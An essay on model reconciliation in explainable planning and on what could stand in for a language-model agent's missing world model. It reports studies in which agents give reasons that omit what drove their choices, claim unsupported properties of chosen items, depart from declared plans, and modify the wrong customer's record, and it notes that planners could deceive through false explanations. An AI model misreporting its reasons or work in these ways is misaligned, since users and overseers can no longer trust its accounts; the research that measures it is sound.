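# Model reconciliation when an AI agent has no explicit world model

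## How model reconciliation works when both models are written down

Model reconciliation is a theory of explanation from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. The theory holds that people find a program's plan puzzling when they picture the task differently from the program. They may not know that a corridor is blocked, or that a robot has to fold its arm before it can drive. The program explains its plan by telling the person about only as many of these differences as they need, or about that many, for the plan to make sense. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. Earlier planners had justified a plan purely in terms of their own model of the task. The researchers called this a "soliloquy", which they considered good enough for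 an expert debugging the planner but unrealistic for most other users.

The theory assumes that the program has an explicit model, a written description of the task that people can inspect and that the program uses to compute its plans. Many AI agents now in use have no such description. A language-model agent, which plans without one, is a language model that chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and reads the result before choosing the next. Its implicit model is whatever information about the world shapes its choices. Several things might take the place of the written description: the assumptions the agent writes out, the beliefs that best explain its behaviour, information read from inside the network, or an explicit model kept in separate software. Judging any of these requires knowing what the written model contributes when there is one.

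### One plan, two models

A planning model lists facts that can be true or false, such as "the block is at location 1". A state is the set of facts that hold at a given moment. Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before the agent can take it), effects (facts that it makes true or false) and a cost. The model also contains an initial state and a goal. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, or infinity if some step is impossible or the plan does not reach the goal. A plan is optimal in a model when no other plan has a lower cost in that model. Planning software usually reads the model from a file written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation.

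Let A be the agent's model, U the user's, and π a plan that is optimal in A. If π is also optimal in U, there is nothing to explain, since the user could not have done better. If it is not, the user can think of a plan that looks better and wants to know why the agent passed it over. An explanation, in the 2017 formulation, is a set of edits E to the user's model that narrows this gap. The explanation is complete when it closes the gap:

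cost of π in (U + E) = lowest cost of any plan in (U + E)

To find such a set, Chakraborti and colleagues turn each model into a list of statements. Each statement either places a fact in the initial state or the goal, or gives an action a precondition, an effect or a cost. An edit adds or removes one statement in the user's list and must bring that list closer to the agent's, so the agent may not tell the user anything its own model contradicts. The search starts from U and tries smaller sets of edits before larger ones. For each set, the planner finds the lowest-cost plan in the edited model and compares its cost with that of π. The first set for which the two costs match is the shortest complete explanation.

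Completeness is one of several desirable properties of an explanation. Conciseness means few edits, on the assumption that a long explanation is harder to take in. Monotonicity is stricter than completeness because it requires the plan to stay optimal no matter which of the remaining differences the user learns about later. These properties can conflict. Giving the user the whole difference between the models is complete and monotonic, but it can be very long. Listing only the differences that concern actions in the plan is quick, but it can leave the user with an alternative that still looks better.

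How much shorter a minimal explanation is than a full list of the differences between the models depends on the task. In the Rover benchmark, the two models differed in ten places, and one or two edits were enough. In the Logistics benchmark, they differed in five places, and the user needed four or all five edits. The search for a minimal explanation can be slow, because each candidate requires planning again. For one problem in BlocksWorld, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks, the search time rose from 18.2 seconds with three differences to 6,849.9 seconds with ten.

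In general, model reconciliation means explaining a plan by telling the user about those differences between the agent's model and the user's that make the plan look right once the user accepts them. Optimality, in the sense of lowest cost, is only one way for a plan to look right. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, a survey by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), allows any property that agent and user are supposed to agree on, such as the plan's soundness. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need optimal plans in general; for systems that mix continuous and discrete change, no algorithm can find an optimal plan in every case.

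### The Fetch robot

The standard example concerns Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. Fetch must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. The task is to carry a block from one location to another, and every action costs 1.

The robot's plan has four steps: pick up the block, tuck the arm, move, put down the block. A user who does not know about the balance problem expects three: pick up, move, put down. The two models differ in three statements, all present in the robot's model and absent from the user's:

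- moving requires a tucked arm;
- moving requires a lowered torso;
- tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

In the user's model, the robot's plan works but takes four actions when three would be enough, so the tucking looks like wasted effort. The three statements have only eight combinations, so a person can do the whole search by hand.

| Statements the user has accepted | Cheapest plan in the user's model | The robot's four-step plan |
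|---|---|---|
| None | 3 steps | Works, but one step too long |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | 4 steps | Optimal |
| Moving requires a lowered torso | 4 steps (crouch instead of tuck) | Fails |
| Tucking lowers the torso | 3 steps | Works, but one step too long |
| Tucked arm and lowered torso required | 5 steps (tuck and crouch) | Fails |
| Tucked arm required; tucking lowers the torso | 4 steps | Optimal |
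| Lowered torso required; tucking lowers the torso | 4 steps | Optimal |
| All three | 4 steps | Optimal |

A single edit, "moving requires a tucked arm", rules out the three-step plan and makes the four-step plan optimal. No other single edit does both, so this is the shortest complete explanation. However, it is not monotonic. If the user later reads in the manual that the torso must also be down, but still doesn't know that tucking lowers it, they will think the robot needs a separate crouching step and that the four-step plan fails. To prevent this, the robot has to give two statements. Chakraborti and colleagues use "moving requires a lowered torso" and "tucking lowers the torso"; the table shows that "moving requires a tucked arm" and "tucking lowers the torso" would work equally well.

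A user may also ask a narrower question, such as "why not just pick it up, move and put it down?" *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) treats this as a separate and easier problem, in which the explanation only has to show that the robot's plan works and has a lower plan cost than the alternative the user named. For Fetch, the answer happens to be the same single edit.

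### A test with people

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in a follow-up also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested whether people give and understand explanations of this form. In their mock search-and-rescue mission, a robot is inside a damaged building and a human commander is outside. The commander's map dates from before the disaster, so it shows corridors as open that rubble now blocks and leaves out paths that have opened since.

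In the first experiment, students played the robot. For each of 12 routes, they saw the route, the true map and the commander's outdated map, and explained the route by marking changes on the commander's map. The researchers excluded five people who had misread the instructions, which left 22. Twelve of them had to show that the route was correct and optimal, and most of their explanations included every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced the shortest complete explanation, which is the kind the algorithm searches for.

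In the second experiment, 27 participants played the commander. On each of 12 maps, they judged whether the robot's route was the best available or merely workable, and they could ask for an explanation in the form of changes to their map. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for an explanation. They also believed they would lose 400 for accepting an impossible route, although none of the routes was impossible. Those who asked for explanations mostly judged correctly, and in a questionnaire afterwards most participants called the explanations helpful and easy to understand. Because every participant could ask for explanations, the experiment doesn't cleanly measure how well people would have done without them.

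Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was already optimal on their own map. The formal theory assumes that users plan as well as the software does, but these users evidently did not trust themselves to. The study also measured the main alternative to explaining, in which the robot does what the commander expects. Routes that were optimal for the robot had a cost of 5.5 on average and needed about 2.5 map changes to explain, while routes that needed no explanation had a cost of 16.

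The samples were small and mostly young, and the setting favored the theory because all the differences were in a map, where anyone can see them at a glance. In the conference version of the study, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues add that they had primed the first group to mark changes on the map, because they started from the premise that communicating differences is valuable. They also grant that having both models available can be a strong assumption, but defend it for rescue teams that start from the same blueprint. So the experiments are decent evidence that people can use a list of differences once somebody has it, but they don't show how to get the list.

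### Three jobs for one file

The Fetch explanation depends on the file that contains the robot's model, and the file does three different jobs.

Because the agent's model is written down, an explanation can be true or false of the agent. "Moving requires a tucked arm" truly describes the robot's planning because that precondition is in the model from which the software computed the plan, and anyone who doubts it can open the file. The statement may still be false of the physical robot. As Sreedharan and colleagues stress, the agent's model need not match the world, and the agent can explain only in terms of its own model. The rule that edits must agree with that model keeps explanations honest. The 2017 paper already notes that a planner freed from the rule could generate false explanations and deceive the user, and Chakraborti and Kambhampati treat that possibility formally in *(How) Can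 AI Bots Lie?*. Such a lie might satisfy the user just as well as the truth, and only a comparison with the agent's model would reveal the difference.

The file also supplies a vocabulary. Every model is a list of statements of a few fixed kinds, so the differences between the models form a finite set that a program can count and search. This works only if both sides share the terms. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) warn in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that many systems trained on data develop internal representations that may not translate directly into words a person would use.

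Finally, a written model makes it possible to check whether an explanation worked. Once the user has accepted the edits, the planner can run again on the edited model to confirm that the plan is now optimal there. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) extends this check to a dialogue for cases where the robot does not know the user's model. A program on the user's side receives a plan with an explanation, tests whether the explanation can be applied to the user's model, applies it, and checks that the plan works. It then looks for a shorter plan, which it sends back as an objection if it finds one. Otherwise it accepts the original plan. Changes to the agent can be checked in the same way, by editing the agent's file and running the planner again to see how the plan changes.

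Anything that replaces the missing model in this comparison (a stand-in) must do these jobs in some other way, or its defenders must argue that the jobs it doesn't do are unnecessary.

### Why a language-model agent has no such file

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation that turns text into probabilities for what comes next. Three things go into or come out of that calculation, and each might seem to contain the agent's model of the world.

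The weights are the numbers, typically billions of them, that training sets and that stay the same across conversations. The context is all the text the model receives at a given step: its instructions, the conversation so far, the results of earlier tool calls and its own earlier reasoning. The activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes from the weights and the context to produce its output. An instance of the model is a single run, with fixed weights and one particular context. Two instances with the same weights can behave quite differently because their contexts differ.

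The agent's weights are stored in a file, but no entry in it is a rule such as "deleting a folder requires a copy". The effect of each number depends on many others, and the agent uses the same numbers for cooking advice and server maintenance. The weights also can't contain what the agent has learned about a particular machine in the past ten minutes.

The context is at least readable and often contains relevant facts, but it is not a planning model. A PDDL planner uses every precondition in the file and nothing else, whereas an agent can ignore something stated plainly in its context or rely on an assumption that isn't written there, for example that servers of a certain kind usually have backups.

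The activations come closest to what the agent uses to make a choice. But they are long lists of unlabelled numbers that change at every step, so extracting a statement such as "the backup is running" requires a way to translate them and a reason to trust the translation.

So an agent with no explicit world model has no single object that determines whether an explanation of the agent is true, lists the terms for comparing views, and allows a check by planning again. We can tell the agent something new and run it again, but that shows only what one instance did after reading one more sentence. This is weaker evidence than a planner provides by computing the best plan from an edited file.

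One might object that the theory has always coped with one unwritten model, the user's, so an approximation should be good enough for the agent's model too. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that "there is, of course, no PDDL inside the human's head". Their algorithm uses the agent's approximation of the user's view, and some later systems instead learn to predict which statements will make a plan understandable. With language models, the user's side is often even less formal. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) counts a language model's use of earlier remarks in a conversation as an implicit picture of the user, as opposed to an organised record of what the user has and has not understood.

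A wrong guess about the user produces an unhelpful explanation, perhaps one that repeats what the user already knew, and the user can point this out. But if the guess about the agent is wrong, the explanation is false, and the user may well be satisfied with it anyway.

### Who corrects whom

In the Fetch example, the agent's model is right and the user's is incomplete, so the explanation corrects the user's model. An explanation can also let the user spot a mistake in the agent's model and correct it. The 2017 paper mentions this possibility only in passing, and the 2021 version treats it as part of a wider explanatory dialogue that the basic theory does not cover.

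Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, try to reconcile the models in both directions at once. They observe that earlier methods typically treat either the human or the robot as the expert to whom the other must adjust, though in practice neither is likely to start with complete knowledge. In their framework, each side has its own set of facts and predicts what the other will do. The two exchange explanations until each side's predictions are close enough to the other's actual behaviour. A conversation begins when the human interrupts or does something the robot's model did not predict. A language model then infers from the human's remark which fact is missing and from whose set. The researchers propose an experiment in which a person and a robot prepare a dinner party, and would measure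 agreement by counting the facts that would have to change for the two sets to match.

That count is possible because the robot's knowledge is still written in a PDDL model, while the language model handles the conversation. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) also pairs a language model with explicit representations. In such a design, a user's correction changes a line in a file. If the agent is just a language model running in a loop, the correction and the agent's reply that it has understood are both added to the context as text.

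Users' beliefs differ from the facts often enough that both directions of reconciliation matter. For *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), software engineers examined 100 sessions from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real exchanges between coding agents and open-source developers who agreed to be logged. In 47 sessions, the developer's instruction did not match what the task needed. It was incomplete in 24, incorrect in 14 and both in 9. Following the instruction to the letter would not have been enough in any of the 47. The annotators traced 25 of the gaps to the developer's limited view of the project and 17 to preferences, habits or prior experience. *BASIS* illustrates a typical case with a user who sees an error about a missing package and asks the agent to reinstall it, when the package is present but the program is running in a different Python environment.

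The agents recognised the gap and acted on it in only 9 of the 47 sessions. In 22 they carried out the instruction as given, and in 16 they asked a clarifying question that did not correct the user's mistaken belief. The researchers sampled only sessions with more than eight turns and filtered out repetitive ones. Long sessions are probably the ones in which something has gone wrong, so 47 percent is likely too high for coding requests in general, though even half that rate would be a lot. The agents seem to fail partly because they do not use what they can infer. In a separate benchmark of synthetic cases, Ruan and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Sol's solution scores rose by an average of 13 points out of 100 when it was asked to work out the user's belief before solving the problem, rather than just to solve it.

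### The log folder and the backup

In most of the *BASIS* cases, the user has the mistaken view and the agent can find out the truth. The reverse case is harder for the theory to handle. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space on a server. The agent plans to delete a large folder of logs without copying it first, as if a nightly backup covered the folder, but the user knows that somebody switched the backup off.

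Written as a planning problem, this is simpler than the Fetch example. In both models, deleting the folder requires a copy of it to exist elsewhere. The agent's initial state includes the backup copy, and the user's does not. In the agent's model, the best plan has one step, deleting the folder. That plan fails in the user's model, where the best plan has two steps, copying the folder and then deleting it.

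Under the theory, the right explanation is "the nightly backup covers the folder". It is a single edit taken from the agent's model, and the plan becomes optimal as soon as the user accepts it, so it passes every test in the 2017 paper for a correct explanation. But it is false about the server, and a user who accepted it would lose the logs. The user should refuse the edit and correct the agent, which is easy with a planner. The user deletes one fact from the agent's initial state and the software plans again. It now returns the two-step plan, which shows that the correction worked.

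Now suppose the agent is a language model. It proposes the same command to delete the same folder, but there is no written initial state to inspect. Perhaps something in its training or context led it to treat the backup as running. Perhaps it gave no weight to backups and treated old logs as rubbish. Or it may have taken the request to free up space as permission to lose whatever was in the way. All three explanations fit the command equally well. The user's reply that the backup is off helps distinguish them, because an agent that was counting on the backup should now copy the folder first, while one that regards logs as rubbish has no reason to change anything. "I assumed the backup covered it" is a true explanation only in the first case, but it would sound just as reasonable in the others.

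## The view that an agent's model is the set of assumptions it states

When an agent proposes to delete the log folder, the user can't tell whether it is counting on the backup, but they can ask. On one view, the agent's stated assumptions could replace the missing model. The agent writes down what it is taking for granted, and the user compares that text with what they know. Each stated assumption then serves the same purpose as a line in a planner's file.

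### Assumptions as commitments

The stated assumptions are already in the user's language, so someone who knows the server but nothing about neural networks can read a list of six and object to the fourth. Model reconciliation needs this comparison between the agent's assumptions and the user's.

One objection is that the agent may state one assumption while something else drives its choice. Defenders of the view can reply that a stated assumption is a commitment, which binds the agent whether or not it describes the agent's inner workings. A builder who signs a specification for copper pipes has to install copper pipes, even if he privately thinks plastic is just as good, and the client can inspect the pipes and complain if they aren't copper. Similarly, when an agent writes "I am deleting this folder on the basis that the backup covers it", the user can check, without looking inside the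 network, whether the backup does cover the folder and whether the agent still goes ahead after learning that it doesn't.

Unlike a builder, an agent has no money or reputation to lose, so its commitments bind only if a person or a program enforces them. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming assistant with this kind of enforcement. Aporia asks the programmer yes-or-no questions about the design, such as whether authors should be able to see who reviewed their paper. The answers go into an editable list, and Aporia writes a set of tests for each entry before it writes the program.

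Fourteen programmers did one task with Aporia and another with Claude Code, both using the same underlying language model. Afterwards they described from memory what their program did, and the researchers compared the descriptions with the code. On average, 4.7 percent of the rules they described were wrong with Aporia and 12.1 percent with Claude Code. The study was small, and many entries in the list were the programmer's own decisions, which the agent had only drawn out. Still, model reconciliation aims for this result, in which the user's picture of the task matches what the agent is working from. Participants rated the list 4.4 out of 5 and were least keen on the tests, which make the commitments binding and scored only 3.3.

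### Which statements affect the action

A statement causes an action only if it comes before the action and makes a difference to it. Many lists of assumptions fail the first condition. In *AssumptionMiner*, Wu (2026) counts a proposition as an implicit assumption of a program if the request does not state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and a different choice would also have satisfied the request but produced different behaviour. For example, a request for a login system may not say how to store passwords, and the model may choose MD5, an outdated and weak method. Once the code is finished, a language model reads it alongside the request and lists every decision the request did not require. A reader can check this list against the code, but the list played no part in producing the code. An entry becomes a cause only when the user changes it and the tool rewrites the corresponding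 lines.

Clarifying questions come earlier, and the user's answer enters the context before the agent acts. But agents seldom ask. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) took research questions from three benchmarks and removed details that real users often leave out, such as the population of interest or the precise technical term. When all such details were missing, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13 to 18 percent of runs, depending on the benchmark, and two smaller agents trained for research asked in 2 percent or fewer. In 48 to 93 percent of runs, agents answered without any sign of having noticed that details were missing, and in most of the rest they stated an assumption and carried on.

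Answers still lost quality when the agent stated its assumption, and in three of the four conditions they lost more than when the agent noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is serious, which would make those cases harder to begin with. That seems plausible, so the comparison can't show that stating assumptions does harm. The agents also produced the whole report without waiting for the user to confirm the assumption, and stating an assumption can hardly help if the user reads it only after the work is finished.

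A plan that the agent shows for approval avoids that problem, because the plan stays in the context while the agent carries it out. Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four language models and eight variations of a plan. A standard plan improved results, reminders reduced departures from it, and a poor plan gave worse results than no plan. Written plans therefore affect what agents do, but these plans were part of the agent's instructions, and an agent might follow its own plan less closely.

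Visible reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer, can similarly influence the answer because it is in the model's context. But the answer doesn't have to depend on it.

A written belief summary comes closest to forcing an agent's model to be the assumptions it states. In ABBEL, a system from Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), the agent does not keep its history. At each step, the model reads its previous summary, its last action and the result, then writes a new summary. In a separate call, it chooses the next action from only the task instructions and the new summary. Anything the agent has learned during the task can therefore affect its next action only through text that a user can read.

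What the model learned in training can still affect its behavior without passing through the summary. In word- and code-guessing games, Lidayan and colleagues found that some models wrongly assumed a secret code could not repeat a character, which led to errors in their summaries. Restricting models to the summary instead of the full history also reduced their success, by up to 50 percent for DeepSeek V3, 58 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 17 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, often because the summary left something out or contained an error that later summaries repeated.

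Training narrows the gap between models that see the full history and models that see only summaries. In a collaborative coding task, a small model with the full history passed 52 percent of tests, and one limited to summaries passed 46 percent. Rewarding summaries from which the model could reconstruct the latest message raised the latter's score to 48 percent. In a code-guessing game where a program could work out the correct beliefs and compare them with the summary, training closed the gap completely.

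### A list for the log folder

Suppose the agent plans to delete the logs and states the assumption "the nightly backup covers this folder". The user replies that the backup is off, and the agent copies the folder first. The exchange would have gone just as well if the agent had stated "nobody needs these old logs". Both are implicit assumptions by Wu's definition, since the agent's command acts on the folder as if either were true. The user doesn't have to know which one produced the command, because either would reveal the disagreement before the logs are deleted. The view's main strength is that it can prevent the loss without settling what went on inside the agent.

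A list of stated assumptions serves the three purposes of a planner's file less well. An explanation can be checked against the list, but this shows only whether it is true of what the agent has committed itself to, not of what produced the plan. The list also supplies a vocabulary, but an agent can word one assumption in many ways, so a program can't just subtract the user's list from the agent's. When Wu tuned an automatic measure of whether two descriptions named the same decision, its best setting agreed with human judgement on 24 of 30 pairs.

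Checking a correction is also harder, because the agent's new plan may not depend on the corrected line. AssumptionMiner comes closer to how a planner works by rewriting only the code linked to the changed entry, but it identified the right lines for only 56 to 64 percent of the entries that people had checked, depending on the method. Some assumptions also have no corresponding line for a tool to find. For example, a command to delete a folder contains nothing about backups.

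### The line that is missing

A plan rests on indefinitely many assumptions, such as that the disk is the one the user meant, that no program is writing to the folder, and that the clock is right. No agent could list them all, and the one that matters may be among those it leaves out.

Even very short programs contain several assumptions. Wu collected 180 programming tasks averaging about eleven lines of code, and the reference lists for them contained 676 assumptions, or 3.8 per task. GPT-4o compiled the lists and two developers checked only those for 30 tasks, so the true number may well be higher. On a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both omissions and false entries, a combination of two open models scored 0.82 for finding assumptions of the right category. The score fell to 0.66 when the description also had to name the same decision as the reference list.

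Coding agents' plans similarly omit many points about constraints and testing. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared what agents worked out before coding with lists of what they should have covered. Claude Code covered 80 percent of the expected points about where to make a change, but only 42 percent of those about constraints and how to test the result. The figures were 66 and 37 percent for Codex, and 44 and 25 percent for OpenCode. A line such as "keep a copy of anything you delete" would belong under constraints.

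Sometimes an agent sees nothing to suggest that it is making an assumption. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes agents that look up a customer's record and change it. If two customers match and the lookup returns only one, many agents change the record they can see. In one constructed case, agents altered the wrong customer's account and leaked that person's data. They assumed there was only one match, but an agent that sees only one has little reason to state that assumption.

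An assumption missing from an agent's list may be the one that decided its choice. A planner's file is also incomplete, which is one reply in defense of the view, but the planner doesn't act on what its file leaves out. Fetch's model, for example, has no entry for a wet floor, so its planner doesn't take wet floors into account.

A better reply is that the user needs only the assumptions on which the two sides disagree and which affect the plan. Researchers in model reconciliation have always preferred short explanations for this reason. But someone has to pick those assumptions, and the agents in the study by Wen and colleagues mostly failed to notice that anything was missing. Questions from the agent can help users notice what they have missed themselves. Nine of the participants in the Aporia study commented that the assistant raised points they had not considered. *Because we have LLMs,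 we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* proposes ending a conversation with a written summary that both sides can correct. It also accepts that conversation may miss important behaviour, particularly in a deceptive model, and recommends direct inspection where the stakes are high.

Defenders can also borrow another idea from contracts, the standing rule. A builder has to follow the building code even on points the specification doesn't cover, and an operator can likewise require every agent to confirm that a copy of a folder exists before deleting it. This is probably the right policy for actions that nobody can undo. The customer-record problem has a similar fix, a lookup that checks the street the user gives on the server. It is designed so that an agent using it cannot change or reveal the wrong record as long as the user tells the truth. But in both cases the protection comes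 from a person who foresaw the danger, not from the agent's list of assumptions. The incompleteness objection therefore seems to me decisive against treating the list as the agent's whole model, though not against using it.

### Reasons that do not match the choice

The other objection is that the assumptions an agent states may not be the ones behind its choice, because a model can choose for one reason and then compose a different, sensible one. Researchers can't look up what caused a choice, so they add a possible cause to the input and check whether the explanation mentions it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) illustrates the method with a model that judges the sentence "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report". If inserting the word "secretly" changes the judgement, the word made the difference, and a faithful explanation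 should mention it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this method to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or information from an unauthorised source. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged it in 40 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the model. A 2025 test found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

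Users often see only the final answer, which reveals less than the reasoning. In a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), 55 percent of 10,506 cases had words related to the hint in the reasoning but none in the answer, and another 12 percent had none in either. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had acknowledged hints in its reasoning more often than any other model, included them in the reasoning but not the answer in 92.5 percent of cases. These figures are rough because the study searched for keywords, some as common as "pattern" and "source", and counted every answer that matched the hint, including any the model would have given without it.

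The same thing happens in decisions closer to an agent's work. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on decisions such as whether to halt a deployment. Changing only how a report was framed reversed between half and four-fifths of the decisions selected for the test, yet the models' explanations mentioned the framing in only 20 to 68 percent of cases. Framing is harder to put into words than a changed number, which may explain part of the gap. Recent models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so there is less text to check.

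Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested models' stated reasons by supplying the facts they said were missing. If a model rejected a film because its profile did not give the director's date of death, he added a sentence with such a date and asked again. In one of three experiments on small open models, adding the missing fact changed the choice more than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but the other two did not confirm this. In nearly a third of the specific complaints, the fact the model called missing was already in the profile. The stated reasons therefore had some effect on the choice some of the time, which is about what one would expect if models often write them to fit the choice.

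Agents also make false statements about the option they have chosen. Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *Phantom Merge*, studied agents that search among several products, flights or accounts, choose one, and then attribute to it properties that the evidence about it does not support. Across four open models and four kinds of task, this happened in 0.4 to 54.1 percent of runs. In a sample of shopping runs that the benchmark scored as correct, 30 to 56 percent contained such a claim, but the researchers had deliberately filled the sample with likely cases. These errors concern the chosen item, so they don't show that the agent misreported its reasons for choosing it.

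The false claims are still a problem for this view because of their form. In shopping, 63 to 96 percent of them repeated something the user had asked for as though the agent had observed it. For example, a user asks for a waterproof jacket, and the agent says the jacket it chose is waterproof, although the listing had no such information. A line-by-line comparison would find perfect agreement because the agent's statement copies the user's request.

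### Whether agents keep their commitments

Someone who regards statements as commitments can accept most of this evidence. On this view, a false claim about a jacket is a broken warranty, which the user can prove from the listing, whatever the model was computing when it made the claim. Zhu and colleagues added a step that revised or deleted suspect claims using what the agent had observed about the chosen item. This cut the share of shopping runs with a false claim from 51 to 6 percent, measured mainly with their own detector. Treating statements as commitments changes the question from whether agents describe themselves accurately to whether they do what they have written.

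Agents left to themselves often don't follow the plans they state. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write a plan and then act with the plan in view. A program checked whether the agent carried out the declared steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. On one web-browsing benchmark, 42 to 68 percent of runs passed. On the other three benchmarks, 12 to 45 percent did, and in simulated household tasks almost no plan of eight or more steps passed. The test is strict, since an agent that sensibly drops a bad step fails it.

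The researchers then gave each plan to software that enforces the plan's structure. The success rate rose from 48 to 92 percent on the household tasks and from 36 to 44 percent on a set of real software bugs. Some of the gain must come from something other than enforcement, because one of the enforcing programs also tries several plans and keeps the best result. But the experiment shows that commitments can hold when something other than the language model enforces them.

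That works only for assumptions a program can test. For example, a script can test "The nightly backup covers this folder" by looking for the copy before it allows the deletion. No script can test "Nobody needs these old logs", although stating it would have alerted the user equally well.

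## The view that an agent's model is whatever beliefs best predict its behaviour

A user can test whether the agent acts as if nobody needs the old logs, even though a script can't check whether anybody does. Suppose the agent still plans to delete the folder after being told that the backup is off, but stops when told that an auditor has asked for last year's logs. Then the belief that nobody needs the logs predicts its behaviour better than the belief that the backup covers them, whatever the agent wrote in its list of assumptions.

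Some philosophers hold that a description of an agent's beliefs is true if it predicts the agent's behaviour well. If they are right, an observer can question the agent, watch what it chooses and work out which beliefs would explain its answers and choices. These beliefs then take the place of the planner's model file.

### Belief as a tool of prediction

The view comes from interpretationism, a theory of mind that the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson developed from the early 1970s. People predict one another's behaviour by asking what the other person wants and believes. Without knowing anything about a man's neurons, we can predict that he will probably walk to the kiosk if he wants coffee and believes the kiosk sells it. Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance. In an abstract in PsychTable's *Intentional Stance*, he counts anything that the strategy can predict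 and explain as an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote Goldstein and Lederman's version of the theory, under which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) uses three criteria for whether attributing beliefs and desires predicts behaviour "well enough". The predictions have to be accurate, cover many situations that can be described independently, and be easy to derive. An apple's "desire to fall" is easy to apply but predicts nothing, because we can tell that the apple has the desire only when it falls. A man's desire for coffee predicts not only that he will drink some, but also that he will stop after several cups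 and may want more tomorrow.

Lederman and Mahowald think that language models plausibly meet the standard. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like, it may answer that Lu does research, teaches students and reads French. Saying that the model believes Lu is a French history professor makes its next answer easy to predict, whereas nobody could predict it from an explanation in terms of training data and weights, even though that explanation would be correct. The model can make some mistakes about Lu and still have the belief, just as a person can misspeak. But if its answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent, attributing the belief would not help predict them, and an interpretationist would stop doing so.

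If an agent's beliefs are whichever ones best predict its behaviour, a thermometer might also have beliefs about the weather. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes Dennett's answer, that attributing beliefs to a system must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. Even with that restriction, according to *AI Wellbeing*, every viable version of interpretationism implies that language agents have beliefs and desires.

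Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are less sure. They find it natural to say that a coding agent has beliefs about the code, since it splits a task into parts, runs tests and changes its approach when something fails. But small changes in a prompt can produce very different behaviour, which they consider potentially the most serious threat to the claim that it has beliefs. A defender might reply that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the variation.

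Model reconciliation can use elicited beliefs without settling whether machines have minds. If an attributed belief predicts what the agent will do on this server under several different requests, the user can compare that belief with their own picture of the server. The attribution can also turn out to be false if the agent does something other than what it predicts.

### Predicting the user instead of modelling them

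Researchers in model reconciliation had already done something similar with the user's model. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) wanted to explain a robot's behaviour to people whose beliefs nobody had written down. Even a model learned from conversations with a user might use terms that the user doesn't think in, so they dropped the user's model and learned to predict the user's reactions instead.

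The robot still has a written model of its own, a Markov decision process, which lists the possible situations and actions, the chance that each action leads to each new situation, and the reward for getting there. In the standard example, the robot carries boxes across a warehouse to a chute. Sometimes it detours to a docking station, where it recharges its battery and fragile boxes have to be inspected. A new employee who sees the detour can't tell what it is for.

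The robot has a stock of short messages that state parts of its model, such as the rule about inspecting fragile boxes. People read some of the messages, watch the robot move, and mark each step as understandable or not. From these marks a program learns a labelling model, L. Given one step and the messages a person has read, L returns 1 if the person would find the step understandable and 0 if not. The robot then looks for the set of messages M that makes this total as small as possible:

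cost of M + α × (number of steps that L labels 0, given M)

The constant α sets how much a puzzling step counts relative to a longer explanation. Suppose each message adds 1 to the score, each puzzling step adds α = 5, and the detour contains two puzzling steps. Giving no explanation scores 10. If the inspection rule makes both steps understandable, stating it scores 1, and adding that this box is fragile raises the score to 2. The robot therefore gives only the rule, which has the lowest score.

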